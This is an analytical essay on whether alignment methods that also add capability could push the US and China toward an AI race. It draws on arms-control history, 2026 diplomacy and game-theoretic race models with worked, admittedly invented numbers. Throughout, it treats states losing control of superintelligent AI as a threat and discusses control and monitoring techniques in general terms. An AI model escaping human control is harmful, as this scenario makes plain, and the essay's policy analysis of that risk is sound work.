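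AI is close to the worst case for arms control by Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, because its protective and offensive uses look alike and companies, hospitals and armies all use versions of the same models. SDI was a military program, so the United States could have opened it to inspectors, at some risk, without also opening its banks and software companies.

### Which safety research rivals could share

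Two rivals could still work together on research that reveals little and adds little capability. Bucknall and colleagues assess four kinds of work for four risks: cooperation could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm.

| Kind of work | Example | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security; a hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
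| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Few technical risks, though countries may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Either side could use it to build capability, or tamper with it |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Some tests need sensitive knowledge or reveal ways to get more out of a model |

They consider verification and protocols the easier areas. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little.

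Verification might make protective AI projects easier to tell from offensive ones. Finding out what data a developer used is intrusive, but confirming a claim that a model was trained on a particular dataset is a narrower task, and researchers have begun to work on it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of limited inspection to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A government might one day let a rival confirm that a model's training data included no military planning, though someone would have to examine the data, and the owner could retrain the model afterward.

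The list of four areas omits the hardest case, which is developing better methods for training a model to do what its developer intends. The paper doesn't claim to cover everything, and it mentions RLHF at the start as an example of safety research that improves performance. But an alignment breakthrough would most likely be a better training method, so the paper's cautious optimism about verification and protocols doesn't extend to sharing the breakthrough itself.

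### Proposals to share in 2026

Several American analysts proposed more ambitious sharing with China in 2026. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposed that the two countries compare how they test models for extreme risks, including how they organize the teams that try to make a model misbehave. Singer would not have them share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts that get sensitive information out of a model. Talks in Geneva in 2024 had achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its limits on chip exports.

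Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. This rule for deciding what to share is sensible but hard to apply, because there are no agreed units for safety or capability. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety tests it studied closely tracked general capability, so a gain in measured safety could partly be a gain in capability.

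Sheehan wants talks to give each side confidence that the other understands the risks, which experts can often judge from a serious conversation. He doesn't think talks need to create trust in the other side's intentions. Confidence of this kind could reassure Beijing that an American laboratory won't lose control of its AI through carelessness. It wouldn't reassure a Chinese official who fears American domination, and evidence that the Americans could control their systems very well might worry that official more.

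The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went furthest, proposing that both countries commit to publishing their latest research on alignment and control. It said there was a case for the United States publishing some of its safety practices even if China did not, because Americans would be safer if Chinese models were less likely to escape control. The United States had a similar interest in sharing locks for nuclear weapons (permissive action links, or PALs) with the Soviet Union.

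The proposal depends on the claim that better alignment and control techniques give no country a long-term competitive advantage. This is more plausible for control techniques, such as monitoring a system for misbehavior, than for training methods. RLHF gave companies an advantage only until their competitors adopted it, but, as RAND warned, even a few months' advantage could matter if progress became very fast.

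Chinese officials may find it hard to tell whether an American AI safety proposal is meant to prevent disasters or to hold China back, since a proposal to restrict dangerous models could do both. Before talks planned for September, a post from the state broadcaster China Central Television asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition, according to the Center for American Progress. The post also said that the United States should first show that any rules would bind American companies.

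### What the two governments have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but had announced no agreement to share alignment methods.

In Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements. The texts are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

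In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief report that doesn't list them. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

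The pledge about military decisions has the weakness Gorbachev complained of, because an outsider can't see whether an officer weighs an AI system's recommendation or approves it in half a second. The incident channel may be more useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Washington could say so before Beijing assumed it was an attack. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message, so the channel would work best if the message came with evidence that Chinese engineers could check.

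### Whether publication solves the problem

Publishing alignment research would avoid the main weakness of Reagan's offer, which was only a promise to share a future technology. A laboratory can publish a method today and can't take it back, and other researchers can then test it and look for hidden flaws.

Gorbachev's point about milk factories still applies, though. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the United States would give away its best training methods when it won't sell China its best chips.

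Suppose the doubts were overcome and a method matched Sheehan's example. Suppose also that the leading country's AI scores 100 on a capability measure, its rival's scores 95, and each country has a 4 percent chance of losing control of its AI. The method raises capability by 2 percent and cuts the chance of losing control by a quarter, to 3 percent.

| Who has the method | Leader's advantage | Chance that at least one side loses control |
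|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.3 percent | 7.8 percent |
| Only the leader | 7.4 percent | 6.9 percent |
| Both | 5.3 percent | 5.9 percent |

With these made-up numbers, publication spreads the capability, but it also returns the leader's advantage to what it was before and makes everyone safer. The rival therefore has good reason to prefer publication to a secret breakthrough. The leader has to decide whether reducing the risk of disaster by one percentage point is worth giving up about two points of its advantage.

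The result is less comforting for a method that adds as much usefulness as RLHF did. Publication would still leave the two rivals level, but it would also help every other government and any criminal group able to train a model. The numbers also don't account for changes in behavior. If both countries responded to the lower risk by building more powerful systems sooner, the total danger could rise, just as better locks on nuclear weapons could increase the danger by encouraging a country to keep more of them ready. Velikhov's warning about two missile shields also applies, because giving both sides the same protection doesn't by itself make either peaceful.

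Publishing an alignment method also doesn't show how anyone uses it. Chinese researchers could read an American paper in full and still not know whether the Pentagon was using the method to train a model for war. They also couldn't be sure the method was current, because a laboratory could publish last year's and withhold this year's.

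## Whether the dual character strengthens the destabilization argument

Protection alone could remove the fear that restrains a government, so the destabilization argument doesn't depend on a technology's dual character. Extra capability strengthens the argument only if it changes what someone does. It might lead a cautious government to go ahead with a dangerous project, or lead its rival to sabotage a project it would otherwise have tolerated.

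Extra capability probably makes restraint harder to maintain, but improved safety often does so more. Several recent models of AI races help explain why, although most treat safety and capability as separate.

### When pausing is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether states would keep to a pause on superintelligence depends on how bad losing control would be. Critics of a pause say no state would keep to one, because whoever went on racing would win. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses gives up some speed but takes no risk, while one that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system.

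A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W is 1 when the winner takes everything. Losing control costs both states C, whichever of them built the system. Each state's expected payoff is:

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own system would stay under control (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races), and s′ is the same chance for its rival's system. C can be greater than 1, so the harm from disaster can exceed the benefit of victory. An influential earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman didn't allow this.

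If the rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

B is the boost in speed from racing, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states do the same thing. In one case that Roussel and colleagues plot, the winner takes everything and B is 1.5. For two equally matched states, the formula then gives a threshold of about 1.6. A similar formula for a state whose rival is racing gives about 8.9. So the outcome depends on C:

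- Below 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and would race if it didn't.
- Above 8.9, both states pause.

Katzke and Futerman also think states are in the middle position, which they call a trust dilemma.

An alignment breakthrough would change these thresholds. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing raises the risk of losing control because it means skipping safety work. If a breakthrough let a state race just as fast with a 3 percent chance of losing control, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 12. A government that thought losing control was five times as bad as winning was good would have joined a mutual pause before the breakthrough but would race after it, even if its rival paused.

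On these numbers, extra capability weakens restraint much less than improved safety does. If a method doubled the boost from racing and left the risk at 15 percent, the threshold would rise only from 1.6 to 2.2. If the method also improved safety, the threshold would rise to about 15, compared with 12 for the safety improvement alone.

Extra capability could even make the leading state more willing to pause, if the gain lengthened its lead whether or not it raced. If its lead gave it an 88 percent chance of winning when both states do the same thing, the leader would pause even against a racing rival if C were above about 1.4, because it would still have a good chance of winning. The state behind would pause only if C were above about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the other state races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

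Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for American leadership in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and that the United States could use part of it to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues, who quote this, reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. A lead makes it easier for a government to be cautious, but the government may not choose to be.

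The model leaves a lot out. It has each state choose only once and assumes both know how bad losing control would be. The 15 percent figure is a rough reading of surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In practice, governments act on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is growing stronger, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Those are signs of concern, but a government sacrifices far less by founding an institute than by giving up a race.

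### Spending safety on speed

Making an activity safer can lead people to take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this effect between two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In the model, when the rivals are holding back from the riskiest versions, risk compensation weakens or even reverses the benefit of making those versions safer.

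Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a system with a 5 percent chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 20 percent chance, and chooses the cautious one. Safety researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version to 12 percent, and the state decides this is low enough and switches to it. The chance of disaster has risen from 5 to 12 percent, although neither version has become more dangerous.

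Robert Trager and four colleagues built a related model of competing companies, which Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app. In this model, a safety breakthrough that reaches every company can leave the systems they deploy just as risky as before, because the companies use the whole gain to improve performance. Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk is highly unlikely to rise in practice, a milder conclusion than Stafford and colleagues reached.

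The model guarantees that safety research makes AI safer in only one case, when companies that care little about safety are already working at the limit of what is technically possible. They can't increase performance any further, so any improvement in safety lowers the risk. But Modeling Cooperation points out in a note that the model ignores safety improvements that push this limit outward. RLHF seems to have done something like this, at least for usefulness. A company at the limit would then use part of the gain to increase performance, though probably less of it than a company far from the limit would. A dual character therefore weakens the model's guarantee.

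A more recent model suggests that some kinds of safety progress encourage restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race or stay level with safety knowledge.

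In the simplest version, the risk is the same however far ahead the leader gets. The outcome then depends on how this risk compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and unconditional racing can't.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible AI progress. A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β.

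If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible at a risk of 0.6. A breakthrough that halved the risk of getting ahead, to 0.3, would rule out pacing. But if alignment research sped up until g was 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the original risk of 0.6 would rule out unconditional racing. Faster safety progress helps because a firm that waits for it gives up less growth.

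Safety research can therefore encourage restraint if it shortens the wait, but discourage it if it makes rushing less dangerous. A sudden breakthrough seems more likely to do the second. A dual-character method would make matters worse if it made each advance in AI more profitable, because that would raise α and both cutoffs. In this example, with α at 3 and g at 0.5, the lower cutoff would be 1, so racing would be the only lasting outcome at a risk of 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

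### An example with invented numbers

None of these models directly compares a method that only adds safety with one that also adds capability. The following example does, in a much simpler setting. It isn't from these papers, and all its numbers are invented.

A leading state can race to build a superintelligence or pause. If it races, it loses control with probability r, an outcome worth −3. If it keeps control, it wins with probability P, which is worth 1, and otherwise gets 0. The expected value of racing is therefore (1 − r)P − 3r. Pausing is worth 0.4, because the state keeps its current position and avoids the risk of losing control.

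The leader's rival loses 1 if the leader wins and keeps control, and 3 if the leader loses control. The rival's expected harm from a race is therefore (1 − r)P + 3r, where r is the probability that the leader loses control and P is the probability that the leader wins if it keeps control.

| What the leader has | r | P | Racing pays | Leader's choice | Rival's harm if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
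| No new method | 15% | 60% | 0.06 | Pause | 0.96 |
| Partial safety gain | 8% | 60% | 0.31 | Pause | 0.79 |
| Capability gain alone | 15% | 80% | 0.23 | Pause | 1.13 |
| Partial safety gain and capability gain | 8% | 80% | 0.50 | Race | 0.98 |
| Large safety gain alone | 2% | 60% | 0.53 | Race | 0.65 |

The partial safety gain and the capability gain are together enough to end the leader's restraint, though neither is enough alone. This is the clearest way a dual character could strengthen the destabilization argument. A large safety gain ends restraint even without a capability gain.

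The capability gain changes the leader's decision only when the risk of losing control is within a certain range. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the leader races once that risk falls below about 5.6 percent, and with an 80 percent chance, the threshold rises to about 10.5 percent. A method that brings the risk between those two thresholds therefore ends restraint only if it also adds capability. If the risk stays above the higher threshold, the leader holds back with or without the added capability.

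How the new method changes the rival's expected harm depends on what the rival expected the leader to do without it. If the leader was going to race anyway, the partial safety gain alone cuts that harm from 0.96 to 0.79, but adding the capability gain raises it to 0.98, slightly worse than with no new method. If the leader would otherwise have paused, the method raises the rival's expected harm from a race from zero to 0.98.

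These results are sensitive to the numbers chosen. If the payoff from pausing were 0.3, the partial safety gain alone would end restraint. If it were slightly more than 0.5, the leader would keep pausing even with both gains. If the leader's loss from losing control were 5 instead of 3, racing with both gains would have a payoff of 0.34, and the leader would still pause. If that loss were only 1, either gain would be enough to end restraint. The capability gain might also raise the payoff from pausing, as a longer lead can in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and the leader might then keep pausing.

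The result also depends on how bad the rival considers each outcome. Delaney regards a controlled American superintelligence and a runaway one as about equally bad for China. If each did the rival 3 units of harm, its expected harm would be 1.98 with no new method, 1.90 with the partial safety gain and 2.45 with both gains. Safer American AI would do little to reassure such a rival, which would have good reason to dislike a method that also added capability.

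Some results don't depend on the exact numbers. As long as the value of pausing stays the same, more safety and more capability both make racing more attractive to the leader. But if a race happens, more capability makes it worse for the rival, while more safety makes it better, provided the rival thinks a runaway AI is at least as bad as the leader's victory.

### Why a dual character could make things worse

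A rival has no reassuring way to interpret a method that adds capability. Suppose the rival in the example expects a race and doubts that the new alignment method works. If the method is meant only to improve safety, at worst it does nothing, and the rival's expected harm stays at 0.96. If the method also adds capability, the expected harm rises to 0.98 if the safety claim is true and to 1.13 if it is false.

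A false claim is worse still if the leader believes it. The leader would then give up a pause because it thought the risk was 8 percent when the risk was 15 percent. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent. A method that makes a model more useful could easily add to this mistake, because people often trust a system that answers them well.

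A longer lead could also make the rival more dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race to develop AI, and those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Stafford and colleagues found the same tendency in their model when the two states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly close to the leader. If the states are less hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. So a capability gain might lead a close rival to develop AI less safely but discourage a distant one from doing so. China's best models are not far behind the American ones, so less safe development is the more worrying possibility.

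Secrecy adds to the problem. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a system. The longer progress stays hidden, the harder it is to sustain pacing at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Outsiders already find alignment methods hard to observe. Unlike a purely protective method, one that also adds capability could extend a firm's hidden lead for months before anyone else knew.

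### Why the effect could be small

Safer AI, unlike SDI, also protects the rival, which is the best reason to doubt that the dual character matters much. In the example, the partial safety gain almost exactly cancels the harm that the capability gain does to the rival in a race.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of a catastrophe. If they race, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Making each company devote 25 percent of its computing to safety, up from 5 percent, lowers this to about 54 percent. A rule that made them all slow down together would lower it to about 4 percent, by stretching the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. These numbers are illustrative, but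 they suggest that safety work is well worth doing in a race, though it reduces the risk much less than slowing down would.

Another reason is that methods may spread too fast to give anyone a lasting lead. In Gan's model, most of the pressure to race comes from the hope of winning the prize. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. The same reasoning suggests that an alignment method's effect on capability would do little to encourage a race if everyone had the method at once. In the invented example, the leader's chance of winning would fall back from 80 to 60 percent, racing would again be worth 0.31, and the leader would go back to pausing.

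RLHF spread quickly, helped by the detailed accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022. But Gan notes that in practice publication is delayed and companies keep some research private. A company or government that thought an alignment method would decide the future balance of power would have much more reason to keep it secret than OpenAI had with InstructGPT. Rapid spread also doesn't address the safety part of the problem, because if every state could race with a 2 percent risk of losing control, they might all decide to race.

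### Gradual gains and missing alarm

Rivals have less reason to panic if AI improves gradually. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one state complete dominance. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI added to military power only gradually, other states could keep up by running their own projects. Delaney thinks steady American progress would give China time to notice and respond, but a sudden jump, for example from a large algorithmic breakthrough, might take it by surprise.

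This is a good argument against expecting a crisis over the next modest improvement in RLHF, but it applies less well to an alignment breakthrough, which would by definition be a jump. A gradual path might also give a rival more time to plan sabotage, not just to catch up.

If RLHF made models much more useful and no government was alarmed when companies first adopted it, that would count against the idea that rivals fear alignment methods with a dual character. But it is unclear how governments reacted to RLHF, and the closest evidence concerns AI in general. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China agree that experts there do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. These experts regard the competition as gradual and think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

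Even a complete lack of alarm about RLHF would be limited evidence of how governments would react to later alignment techniques. In 2022 RLHF turned awkward text generators into helpful chatbots, and few officials could have thought that a chatbot threatened their nuclear deterrent. RLHF was also introduced through technical papers and products, while Reagan announced SDI on television. A government might ignore a method that improves a chatbot and still be alarmed when the same kind of method makes a far more powerful system obedient.

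### The case for an ordinary arms race

The added capability may instead support an argument about an ordinary arms race, which can happen without any shared danger to escape. In such a race, one side becomes stronger and the other tries to catch up, as the Soviet Union did with Kontakt, its copy of an American anti-satellite rocket.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues roughly that AI competitors share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so states will race even if catastrophe is likely and treat the danger as a "cost of doing business". In the terms used by Roussel and colleagues, such states put C below the threshold. If the article is right, an alignment breakthrough has no restraint to remove, and the destabilization argument fails at its first step. An alignment method that added capability would still matter, but only as a better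 chip would.

The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) argues that America can't truly win an AI arms race until it can guarantee that its AI will loyally pursue American goals. On this view, alignment is to AI roughly what accurate guidance is to a missile, and a rival would want to match it like any other military advantage.

The two arguments differ in what would reassure the rival. In an ordinary arms race, the rival could restore the balance by getting its own copy of the method. If the rival mainly fears that the leader will no longer hold back, a copy might not help much, because the leader could still decide to race. The Chinese views that Mazarr reports fit an ordinary competition better. Experts who think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as inventing it are probably worried more about falling behind than about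 an attack that alignment would make possible.

The rival might object less to a faster chip that added the same capability. In the invented example, a chip that raised the leader's chance of winning to 80 percent would give racing a payoff of 0.23, and the leader would keep pausing. The alignment method had the same effect on capability but gave racing a payoff of 0.50. An ordinary arms race alone therefore doesn't explain why the method was more dangerous than the chip.

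But this doesn't show that a dual character is essential. A leader that got the partial safety gain from one laboratory and the faster chip from another would also have a payoff of 0.50 from racing. Its restraint ends because it has both, and AI capability has been improving quickly whether or not alignment researchers contribute to it. A purely protective method might therefore end restraint a year or two later, once enough capability had come from elsewhere.

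A dual character does make it harder for governments to separate the safety gain from the capability gain. If a method improved only safety, two rivals might agree to share it and limit the number of advanced chips each could use, so that both became safer without either extending its lead. They couldn't separate the gains this way if the method also added capability, because any state that adopted it to reduce the risk of losing control would become more capable too, even if it wanted only the safety.
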